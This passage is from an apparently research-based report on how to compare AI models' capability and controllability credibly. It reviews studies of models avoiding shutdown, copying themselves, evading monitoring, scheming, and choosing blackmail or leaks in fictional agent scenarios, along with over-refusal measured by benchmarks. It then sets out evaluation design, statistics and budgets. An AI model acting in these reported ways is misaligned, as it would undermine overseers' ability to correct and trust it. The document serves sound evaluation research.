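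The experimenters argue that the covert score misses Opus's principled response. But it measures controllability better than a score that counts every reaction as resistance, because a model that objects openly leaves the decision to people. Counting every reaction would make Opus look slightly less controllable than Gemini.

### Larger models under opposite instructions

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, asked whether capability makes models harder to steer. The study used InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that could lead a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, evade monitoring or take similar steps that would help with almost any goal. It tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, each in a Base version without instruction training, an Instruct version and a Thinking version trained for longer reasoning.

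Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to every prompt. One encouraged the model to keep working without interruption and preserve its ability to act, while the other required transparency and forbade deception, self-copying and resisting shutdown. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response showed the unwanted behaviour. The table gives the share of usable responses that did.

| Model | Encouraging suffix | Forbidding suffix | Gap |
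|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 points |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 points |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 points |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 points |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 points |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 points |

The suffix had a far larger effect than model size. For the Instruct and Thinking models, it changed the rate by 68 to 79 points, while the two sizes never differed by more than 10 points under the same suffix. Hoscilowicz concludes that greater capability doesn't imply weaker control in this setting.

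The larger Instruct model shows more unwanted behaviour than the smaller one with the encouraging suffix and less with the forbidding one. The larger Thinking model shows less with both. The larger Base model shows less with the encouraging suffix and more with the forbidding one, but the Base models' rates are harder to compare because many responses were unusable. The only count that matches the 4B Base model's 65.91% is 29 out of 44 responses.

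### How many responses the reversal rests on

The paper gives the number of scenarios as 76, but all the Instruct and Thinking rates match whole-number counts out of 71. With the encouraging suffix, the larger Instruct model showed the unwanted behaviour in 58 of 71 responses and the smaller one in 51. With the forbidding suffix, the larger model showed it in 2 and the smaller one in 3. The reversal therefore depends on the larger model having seven more such responses with the encouraging suffix and one fewer with the forbidding suffix.

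Chance could easily produce both differences. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.23 for the difference of seven responses and 1 for the difference of one. The 95% interval for the larger difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The Thinking models' differences of six and four responses have p-values of 0.32 and 0.33.

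Both models faced the same scenarios, so a paired test would be better. It compares the number of scenarios where only the larger model misbehaved with the number where only the smaller one did. The published rates give only the difference between these counts, which is seven. If the counts were 8 and 1, the p-value would be 0.04, but if they were 9 and 2, it would be 0.07. The result would be significant only if there was at most one scenario where the smaller model alone misbehaved. The single response would not be significant under any paired test.

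But chance can't plausibly explain the effect of the suffix, a drop from 58 responses to 2. Hoscilowicz likewise advises readers to focus on gaps of tens of points and treat differences of a few points as no clear change.

The choice of score also affects which model size looks more controllable. With the forbidding suffix, the larger Instruct model refused 14 of the 71 requests on safety grounds and the smaller one refused 4. The larger Thinking model refused 15 and the smaller one 2. If a controllable model must both do the task and avoid the unwanted behaviour, the smaller models score higher. The next table compares the two sizes under four possible scores.

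| Score | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Least unwanted behaviour, encouraging suffix | 4B, by 7 responses | 30B, by 6 |
| Least unwanted behaviour, forbidding suffix | 30B, by 1 | 30B, by 4 |
| Largest change between suffixes | 30B, by 8 | 4B, by 2 |
| Most tasks attempted without unwanted behaviour, forbidding suffix | 4B, by 9 | 4B, by 9 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level when the responses are treated as independent. The lowest p-values, 0.07 and 0.09, are in the last row. That row also penalises refusals, some of which may have been correct.

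The first row is a poor measure of obedience because the operator may have written the encouraging suffix. It better measures how easily an attacker could misdirect the model. Hoscilowicz similarly distinguishes steering by a model's builders from steering by attackers.

Unlike most comparisons, the study used models from one developer and gave them all the same suffixes, so differences between companies can't explain the results. But it tested only two model sizes, with one wording of each suffix and one response per scenario, and it used size and type as a rough guide to capability. In the share-trading scenario, rewording alone moved another Qwen3 model's violation rate from 0% to about 30%. A similar effect here would be much larger than the seven-response difference.

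### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models, enough to calculate correlations between capability and a range of safety benchmarks. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher always meant safer behaviour.

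| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's own view | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues worried mainly that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They therefore focused on the high positive correlations and treated anything below 0.4 as low, including the negative ones. The negative correlations are at least as interesting for controllability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were more likely to repeat the user's view.

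Some of these correlations may come from shared errors. TruthfulQA and several of the capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so a weak model that handles this format badly would score lower on both, which would raise the correlation. The sycophancy result may also depend on format, since switching to free-text answers changed which model looked least sycophantic in Gringras's scaffold study. But Ren and colleagues found a very similar correlation for sycophancy, −0.66, in models without chat training.

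The correlations also come from models from 2024, the most capable of which included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Developers have changed their safety training since then, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

The scoring formula can change the result even when the models and questions stay the same. Researchers can test whether a model's stated confidence is reliable by comparing it with how often the model is right. Ren and colleagues scored this comparison in two ways on the knowledge test MMLU. A measure of only calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96.

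Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The official F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

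where π is the share of unsafe records. With π at 0.527, F1 is 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### When newer models join the comparison

Wang and colleagues also measured safety and capability directly, using the same two knowledge tests to measure every model's capability. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoidance was −0.44). Individual models varied widely, with Mistral Large choosing blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

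The team then added more models. Before the last and largest batch, they predicted an overall correlation between −0.20 and +0.25. The result was −0.16 for 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 new ones. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34.

The data can't establish that the old trade-off has disappeared. The 95% interval for the change in the blackmail correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Using a mix of developers similar to the original one gave about the same result, which suggests that the choice of companies doesn't explain the difference.

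The blackmail scenarios were public by 2025, so newer models may have recognised them or seen them in training, which could hide a real tendency. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once on each benchmark. The knowledge tests don't measure agentic skill, which may matter more for blackmail than knowledge does.

### Several kinds of safety

The correlations may vary so much because the safety tests measure different things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using 192 models and eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. For each benchmark, they estimated how difficult each item was and how sharply it separated safer models from less safe ones, then used these estimates to place the models on a scale.

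They then looked for common factors behind the eight scales, using the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The team named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. This limits how strongly capability can correlate with both. If two traits are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with capability can't add up to more than 1, so a correlation of 0.8 with one allows at most 0.6 with the other. A researcher who tested only truthfulness could therefore find a strong link with capability that doesn't hold for refusals.

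Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. But both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could raise its model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, because the average includes more tests that reward refusing than tests that reward answering.

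Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't compare these factors with a capability score, so their study doesn't show whether more capable models are safer. In one experiment, they used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Using the prompt on every item raised the models' position on the HarmBench scale by a median of 1.69 units. For a typical item that a model passed half the time, that would raise the chance of passing to about 84%. The scale assumes a standard deviation of one unit between models, so the prompt's effect was larger than most differences between models.

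A single benchmark may combine several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. On three of its four tests of harmful requests, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them from the rest. A statistical model with three traits (for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text) had an average error of 0.258, measured by log-loss, compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait model. A capable AI model could therefore score higher than a weaker one on HarmBench because it refuses to reproduce song lyrics, even if it handles dangerous requests no better.

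### Steering the style of a text

Control can also mean getting exactly the change a user asks for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them harder to read and slightly longer. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so they needed no judge. They put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined steering error as the distance between the features the user wanted and those of the text the model wrote.

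Larger and newer models were barely better. The median error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random changes. Larger models were better at changing a feature by the right amount, but they still changed features that the user hadn't mentioned. For instance, when asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal.

Part of larger models' advantage could come from the prompt. When a prompt warned models not to change anything beyond what was requested, the median error in the size of the requested change was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Removing that warning and adding specific instructions brought the 8B model's error down to 0.444. The better prompt helped the 8B model about as much as having almost nine times as many parameters. Chang and colleagues tried the alternative prompts only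 on the 8B model, so the 70B model might have improved with them too.

Extra attempts had a similar effect. When the 8B model wrote four versions of each text and the evaluators kept the one with the lowest error, its median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. This is a best-case score, since the evaluators used the error to choose the version. If they had given only the weaker models four attempts, they could have concluded that smaller models are easier to steer.

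These are harmless requests about style, and a model that can't keep a text informal may still stop when told to. The study is more useful as evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically make models follow instructions more precisely.

### How the comparisons differ

The last column of the next table covers changes to the models' prompts, except where it mentions a different kind of check.

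| Claim | Measure of controllability | Models | How well elicitation matched | Does the result survive a change of prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models scheme more (Apollo Research) | Share of runs with scheming | Newer models from three developers, each against an older one | Partly: same nudges, but evaluators fixed flaws that newer models noticed | The average rise appears with and without the nudge, but the direction varies by task |
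| More capable models are no harder to steer (Hoscilowicz) | Unwanted behaviour under two opposite suffixes | 6 Qwen3 models | Well: same suffixes, but one wording of each and one response per scenario | The size difference reverses for Instruct but not for Thinking, and none is significant |
| Many safety benchmarks track capability (Ren and colleagues) | Scores on many safety benchmarks | 26 chat models | Unclear: answer formats may have held back weaker models on both axes | Not tested, but models without chat training gave similar results for sycophancy |
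| More capable models are worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (Wang and colleagues) | Choices in fictional scenarios | 21, later 40 | Well: same scenarios, but newer models may have recognised them | Not tested, but the correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 with more models |
| Safety is not a single trait (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | Eight safety benchmarks | 134 of 192 | Well: same settings and one response per item | Not tested for the three factors, but a cautious system prompt greatly raised HarmBench scores |
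| Larger and newer models barely improve steering (Chang and colleagues) | Distance from the requested text | Models from five families | Well: same prompt and one attempt in the main test | Tested only on one 8B model, where better prompts made up for the size gap in one part of the error |

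## What would make a comparison across models credible?

Few of these comparisons both gave every model the same test and checked how close each model came to its best performance. An evaluator can give every model either the same test or the same elicitation effort. Both designs are defensible, but they have different weaknesses, so it is better to run both.

### The same protocol for every model

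In the first design, every model gets the same prompts, scaffold, settings and budget. Inspect Evals, an open collection of more than 70 evaluations that AISI and two partners created, works roughly this way. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) explain in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that they use "unelicited" responses, which means they don't adapt the prompts or scaffolds to each model. They chose this for consistency, since nobody can try every elicitation technique on every model.

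A common protocol also makes comparisons more precise, because the models face the same cases. Suppose model A follows a rule in 320 of 400 cases and model B in 340. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, B's lead is 5 points with a 95% margin of 5.3 points, so chance could explain it. But suppose A alone complied in 10 cases and B alone in 30. Abbas and colleagues also calculate the difference case by case, which gives a standard error of

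SE = SD(d) / √N

where d is the difference between the models on one case (−1, 0 or 1) and N is the number of cases. The margin shrinks to 3.1 points, and chance no longer easily explains B's lead.

Even with this design, the same prompt can suit some models better than others, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Giving Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B the same two solved examples reversed the two models' ranking. Whoever wrote the common prompt probably also tried it on some model first, which gives that model an unrecorded advantage.

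### The best effort for each model

The elicitation guidelines of METR (formerly ARC Evals) are an example of the second design. The evaluator practises on one set of tasks and keeps another for the final score. After each round of practice, the evaluator reads the failures and fixes the spurious ones, such as those caused by a bug that cut off the instructions. If the model reasoned wrongly about a technical concept, the evaluator tries to improve its reasoning during practice but accepts any such failures in the final test.

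METR also gives a stopping rule. The evaluator must have fixed every spurious failure in the practice tasks. They must also have dealt with all other major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests that declaration by trying to find one.

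Tailoring elicitation to each model gets closer to what each can do, but it is expensive. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", so work on one model may not help with the next. METR's rule could also lead to very unequal effort, because a model that struggles with its tools has more failures to fix. An evaluator comparing models should therefore declare a budget in advance, such as 16 hours of staff time and $1,000 of compute per model.

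The second design also leaves more room for favouritism. An evaluator may know one model better than the others, or try harder after a disappointing score. METR allows evaluators to count a run as a success if only a spurious failure stopped it. But if a score falls after someone excludes or repeats runs, METR treats the fall as evidence of manipulation, because a developer may want a dangerous capability to look weak. In a comparison, an evaluator might want a model to look better or worse, so a reviewer should check for both increases and decreases in its score.

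Favouritism can also be unintentional. Gringras built his scaffold study mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. He ran all the models through the same code, hid their identities during scoring and repeated the analysis without Opus. The main result for map-reduce held, but he still wants an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

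### Why report both

An evaluator can run the capability and compliance tests in a common set-up, then run both again in a set-up tuned for each model. Combining a capability score from the tuned set-up with a compliance score from the common one would be misleading, because no single version of the system produced both scores. For example, the email assistant might complete more tasks after tuning only because it has stopped waiting for approval, and the compliance score from the common set-up wouldn't show that change.

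If the correlation between capability and compliance is about −0.4 in both the common and tuned set-ups, a badly fitting common prompt is unlikely to be the cause. If it is −0.4 in the common set-up but zero in the tuned one, the result depends on elicitation, and the evaluator should say so instead of choosing one figure. Agreement between the set-ups isn't proof, though, because they share test cases, and a model that recognises a case as a test may do so in both.

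"Best effort" needs a narrower definition when evaluators measure compliance. An evaluator who rewrites the rule until each model obeys it is measuring best-case behaviour. To measure typical behaviour, the evaluator should tune each model only on capability tasks and keep the rule unchanged. To measure worst-case behaviour, the evaluator should search separately for failures, with the same number of attempts on every model.

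### Prompts, runs and judges

Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Messing requires equivalent wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The evaluator should also sample the wordings at random, because someone who picks them by hand may keep the ones that worked on a familiar model. For instance, several people could write 30 candidates, the experts could remove those that change the rule, and a program could draw ten of the rest.

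Abbas and colleagues choose the number of runs per item using a small trial of 100 random items, each run ten times. They compare w, the average variance between runs of the same item, with b, the variance between the items' average scores. K runs per item are enough once w/K is much smaller than b.

Suppose a model complies 80% of the time, with a variance of 0.04 across runs of the same item (w) and 0.12 across items (b). Running each item five times instead of once reduces the standard error of the compliance rate by only about 11%, while testing five times as many items reduces it by 55%. Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design with the same budget that first added questions and then wordings. Repeated runs are more useful for finding rare failures or checking whether a model reliably follows the rule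 in a particular case.

When language models act as judges, the evaluator should use several and check their labels against human labels. NAAIMES recommends a representative sample for this check, but it will contain few violations if they are rare. With a 5% violation rate, 300 responses would include about 15 violations. If a judge caught 12 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 52% to 96%. It is more efficient to draw half of the sample from responses that at least one judge marked as violations, and then weight the results back to the true proportions. The human labelers shouldn't know which model wrote each response.

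With 300 responses from 20 models, there are only 15 per model. That is too few to show whether the judges favour a particular model, but it may be enough to show whether they prefer longer replies or one developer's style.

Some test cases should have known answers. In perhaps a quarter of the cases, the manager should already have approved the message, so that an assistant that never sends email can't get full marks. The evaluator should also test the scoring program on prepared responses, some correct and some incorrect. In ComtradeBench, that test would have revealed that invented records scored as highly as real ones.

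Controls can test the elicitation as well. METR suggests first applying the whole procedure to a familiar model to see whether the score is reasonable. Evaluators can also use a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know the ability exists, they can check whether the elicitation brings it out.

### Tuning, budgets and records

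According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning a prompt on the same items used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

That split leaves few items for comparing models. A quarter of 150 tasks is about 38, and a score of 50% on 38 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Using 50 tasks for tuning and 100 for scoring reduces the standard error to 5 points. NAAIMES notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

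Equal budgets are fairer if the evaluator also shows whether the scores have stopped rising. Suppose two models score as follows on the tuning tasks.

| Hours of tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 40% |
| 8 | 60% | 48% |
| 12 | 62% | 54% |
| 16 | 62% | 60% |

After 16 hours, the models score almost the same, but A has stopped improving and B hasn't, so the final scores probably understate what B can do. B's last gain is only three of the 50 tuning tasks, so the evaluator should treat the curve as a rough guide. The evaluator can also plot a similar curve for compute without extra runs if the log records how many tokens an agent had used when it solved each task.

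NAAIMES asks evaluators to record what they changed at every tuning step, why they changed it, and how it affected the results. A comparison also needs the hours, attempts and compute spent on each model, including those spent on versions the evaluator discarded. Without these figures, nobody can check whether evaluators put more effort into the more capable models.

The capability and compliance tests should use the same system prompt. If the capability prompt instructs a model to finish its tasks without asking questions and the compliance prompt instructs it to wait for approval, the two scores come from differently instructed systems. The capability prompt should therefore include the approval rule, even if this lowers some scores.

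The evaluator also needs to record the exact model version, the provider, the access date and whether any safeguards were on. NAAIMES warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, a provider might allow less text in each prompt, or store the model's weights less precisely to save money. When contributors add a test to Inspect Evals, they check that its results fall within 5% of the published ones. Larger deviations are fairly common because papers often leave out details such as the sampling temperature.

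### Analysing the results

These choices give an evaluator many ways to reach a preferred result. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues (2025), who examined hypothesis tests that relied on labels from language models. About 31% of the hypotheses led to wrong conclusions under some choices of model and prompt. Deliberately choosing the configuration could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

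Preregistration limits this freedom by requiring the evaluator to publish the models, wordings, exclusions, scoring rule and main analysis before collecting data. Gringras's plan listed 29 choices that could affect his results. He varied three of them to produce 18 versions of the main analysis, and nine to produce 384. He later realised that the items he had registered as a sycophancy test didn't measure sycophancy. Because he had preregistered the original plan, readers can see that he added a suitable benchmark in an addendum and kept the old items as a control.

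An evaluator who correlates capability with compliance should recalculate the correlation under each prompt wording and each scaffold, and report the whole range. Some of the variation will come from chance, since each wording covers only part of the data. The evaluator can estimate how much by randomly shuffling the wording labels and recalculating.

Both tests also need a reliability coefficient for ranking models. Evaluators often require 0.7 or 0.8, figures that mostly go back to the psychologist Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory*. He suggested 0.7 for early research (up from 0.5 to 0.6 in his 1967 edition), 0.8 for basic research and at least 0.9 for decisions about individuals. Kishore also lists a threshold of 0.70 for agreement between automatic and human scores, from Williamson and colleagues' work on automated scoring (2012).

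These thresholds are conventions, and nothing changes abruptly at either one. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a test with a reliability of 0.7 orders 82% of model pairs correctly, and one with a reliability of 0.8 orders 85% correctly. If capability has a reliability of 0.9 and the true correlation is −0.5, raising the reliability of the compliance score from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the expected correlation only from −0.40 to −0.42. Reporting the coefficient with its interval is more informative than saying that a test passed.

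A single statistical model can handle most of the conditions together. For example, an evaluator could fit

logit(p) = μ + model + developer + case + wording + (model × wording) + (model × scaffold)

where p is the chance of compliance, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)) and μ is the overall average. The developer term allows for the similarity of models from one company, and the last two terms estimate the interactions that can reorder models.

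The evaluator can get an interval for the correlation by drawing developers, cases and wordings at random with replacement, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results reflects the uncertainty from wording. This interval is rough with only five or six developers, so the evaluator should also recalculate the correlation with each developer left out in turn.

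Researchers who collect published scores can include elicitation effort as another variable in the analysis. This works poorly if effort and capability are closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variation in capability is independent of effort. Effort may also depend on the scores, since evaluators tend to stop once a result looks good. It is better to equalise effort from the start and measure how much each model gained from tuning.

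### What current guidance covers

Official guidance supports many of these standards, mostly for capability tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES built on the draft in July with guidance that UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first on best practice.

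According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation: the randomness of a model's responses and the choice of test items. The draft also acknowledges that prompt format can add variation the analysis doesn't account for. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and want evaluators to reword prompts systematically. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

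In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) go further on statistics. They ask evaluators to state their statistical assumptions, and they demonstrate statistical models similar to the one above on results from 22 language models. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, gives an example with two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On logic puzzles, the reverse was true.

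The same distinction matters for compliance. If a model always breaks a rule in the same 17% of cases, its operator may be able to block those cases. Blocking failures is much harder if any case can fail. But this analysis splits the variation only into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, so it doesn't show how much comes from wording.

HiBayES, a framework for hierarchical Bayesian models, can handle small samples, including tests with fewer than 20 data points. These statistical models can combine information across related tasks or AI models instead of analyzing each one separately, which gives more stable estimates when data are scarce. However, they can't show whether a developer's few AI models are typical of its future ones.

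The largest omission in NAAIMES is controllability. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave, attacks on safeguards and most issues specific to agents, which together make up most of the controllability axis. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. It asks evaluators to score every model in the same way, and says that whether prompts should also be the same depends on the test's purpose. But it doesn't ask evaluators to equalise or report the total effort spent on each model, and it doesn't explain how to match effort across two different tests.

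A newer draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), instead covers uplift, or how much AI systems improve people's ability to carry out tasks. The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

### What a study of 20 models would cost

An evaluator doesn't need to test every combination of these conditions, which would be expensive. Suppose a team wants to compare 20 models using 400 compliance cases, 100 capability tasks, ten wordings and three scaffolds. Each model attempts each compliance case six times, twice per scaffold, with a different wording each time. Each wording is then used on 240 of the cases, and every model gets the same combinations of case, wording and scaffold.

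The next table assumes that a compliance run costs 10 cents, a capability run $5 and a judgment 1 cent. Three judges score every compliance response, and a program scores the capability tasks.

| Part of the study | Design | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 models × 40 cases × 10 wordings × 3 scaffolds × 2 runs | $1,200 |
| Compliance, common set-up | 20 models × 400 cases × 3 scaffolds × 2 runs | $4,800 |
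| Capability, common set-up | 20 models × 100 tasks × 3 scaffolds × 1 run | $30,000 |
| Tuning | 20 models × $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Compliance, tuned set-up | 20 models × 400 cases × 2 runs | $1,600 |
| Capability, tuned set-up | 20 models × 100 tasks × 1 run | $10,000 |
| Second team tunes and tests 4 models again | Same steps as in the tuned set-up | $6,320 |
| Judging | 3 judges × 79,200 responses | $2,376 |
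| Total | | $76,296 |

Staff would spend 320 hours on tuning, 64 on the second team's work and about 30 on labelling 300 responses twice. That is roughly ten weeks for one person, not counting the time to write the cases and build the scaffolds. An automated search for worst-case failures, with 500 attempts per model, would add about $1,300. The second team's results give a rough idea of how much a score depends on who did the tuning.

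The plan saves the most money by spreading the ten wordings over the cases. This costs about $6,200, whereas testing every case with all ten wordings in the common set-up would cost about $62,000, including judging. The pilot does test every combination of conditions, which shows whether the team needs more wordings or scaffolds.

Using several scaffolds also makes the ranking of models more reliable. Suppose the models' true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and wording and cases vary as in the earlier example. If the interaction between model and scaffold is 3.5 points, as Messing estimated for Terminal-Bench 2.0, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.64 and three give 0.81. These figures leave out differences between judges. The capability test needs fewer items because models differ more on it. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 tasks give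 a reliability of about 0.9.

Long agent tasks could cost much more than $5, and the capability tests and tuning already account for most of the budget. A team with less money could tune only eight of the models, which would save about $19,000 and 192 hours. It should choose eight that span the full range of capability, before seeing any compliance results. However, with eight models, a correlation between capability and the gain from tuning would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

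More testing per model can't make up for having only 20 models. Even if the observed correlation between capability and compliance were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.44 to +0.44. Given the reliabilities above, the study could then rule out only true correlations stronger than about 0.5 in either direction. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the real interval would probably be wider. The study could therefore detect or rule out a strong relationship but would probably miss a weak one.

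### Checklist

The figures below suit a study of about this size, and a pilot may justify changing them.

| What to do | Suggested figure |
|---|---|
| Publish the hypotheses, exclusions, scoring rule and main analysis before testing | 1 main correlation |
| Draw equivalent wordings at random from a list that experts have checked | 6 to 10 wordings, 2 experts |
| Test both axes in a common set-up and in a tuned one | 2 pairs of scores per model |
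| Use the same system prompt for capability and compliance | No differences |
| Use several scaffolds in the common set-up | 3 |
| Repeat runs, and use the same number for every model | At least 2 per case and scaffold for compliance |
| Use several judges and check them against people who don't know which model wrote each response | 3 judges, 300 responses |
| Include cases where the model should act, and test the scoring with prepared responses | A quarter of cases, 20 responses |
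| Keep tuning items separate from scored items | 50 for tuning, 100 for scoring |
| Set equal budgets and show whether scores have levelled off | 16 hours and $1,000 per model, 4 points on the curve |
| Log hours, attempts, compute and discarded versions for each model | Every tuning step |
| Have a second team repeat some of the tuning | 4 models |
| Record the model version, provider, date, settings and safeguards | Every run |
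| Report the reliability of the model ranking with its interval | Both axes |
| Recalculate the correlation for each wording and scaffold, and without each developer | Full range of results |
| Include wordings, cases and developers in the interval | 95% interval |
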